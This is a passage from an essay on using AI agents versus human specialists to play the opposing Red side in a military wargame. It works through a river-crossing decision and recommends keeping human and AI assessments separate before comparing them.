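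Better models won't necessarily settle the dispute. Current language models are more capable than the ones Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025) called "untrustworthy". A more capable model will make fewer mistakes about treaties and ammunition, but it could still play Red poorly, because real commanders make mistakes that it would avoid.

### When a human Red cell is worth its cost

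A human Red cell is worth paying for when its answer could change Blue's plan and cheaper evidence can't settle the question. The choice between laying mines first and manning the river positions first shows how to judge whether the answer could change the plan. Compared with manning the positions first, mining first saves Blue 10 vehicles if Red pauses, loses 25 more if Red attacks at once, and makes no difference if Red shifts. Mining first is therefore better only if Red is more than two and a half times as likely to pause as to attack at once.

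The agent paused nearly five times as often as it attacked, which favours mining. But Red's commanders attacked more than twice as often as they paused, and the specialists expect much the same. Even if the true rate of attack were 32%, the bottom of the record's range, Red would have to pause more than 80% of the time to justify mining. That is impossible, because the two rates would add up to more than 100%. Blue should therefore man the positions now. A human Red cell would be very unlikely to change that conclusion, so it would be more useful elsewhere.

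Suppose Blue is instead considering offering the Red commander a ceasefire in exchange for leaving the far bank alone. None of the twelve crossings involved such an offer, so the verdict doesn't cover how the agent would respond to one. The commander's reply may depend on earlier broken promises and on whether he or she believes Blue, and models predict people poorly in games with that kind of history. If the answer would decide whether Blue moves a division, it would be worth having a few specialists play Red for several days.

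The human players should be chosen for their knowledge of Red rather than their availability. Schneider finds that expertise matters more as a game becomes more technical or tactical, and less in games about broad strategy. A river crossing is tactical enough to need specialists. Like the expert reviewers, the players should first predict Red's choices at some of the past crossings.

The human cell and the agent should decide separately. In Global 21, Compton and colleagues kept an AI analysis tool's findings apart from the human analysts' findings and then compared the two. The same arrangement would work for Red. If the human cell accepts the ceasefire and the agent rejects it, averaging the answers would be meaningless. The staff should find out which assumptions led to each answer, such as whether the Red commander has the authority to accept, and then look for evidence on them.
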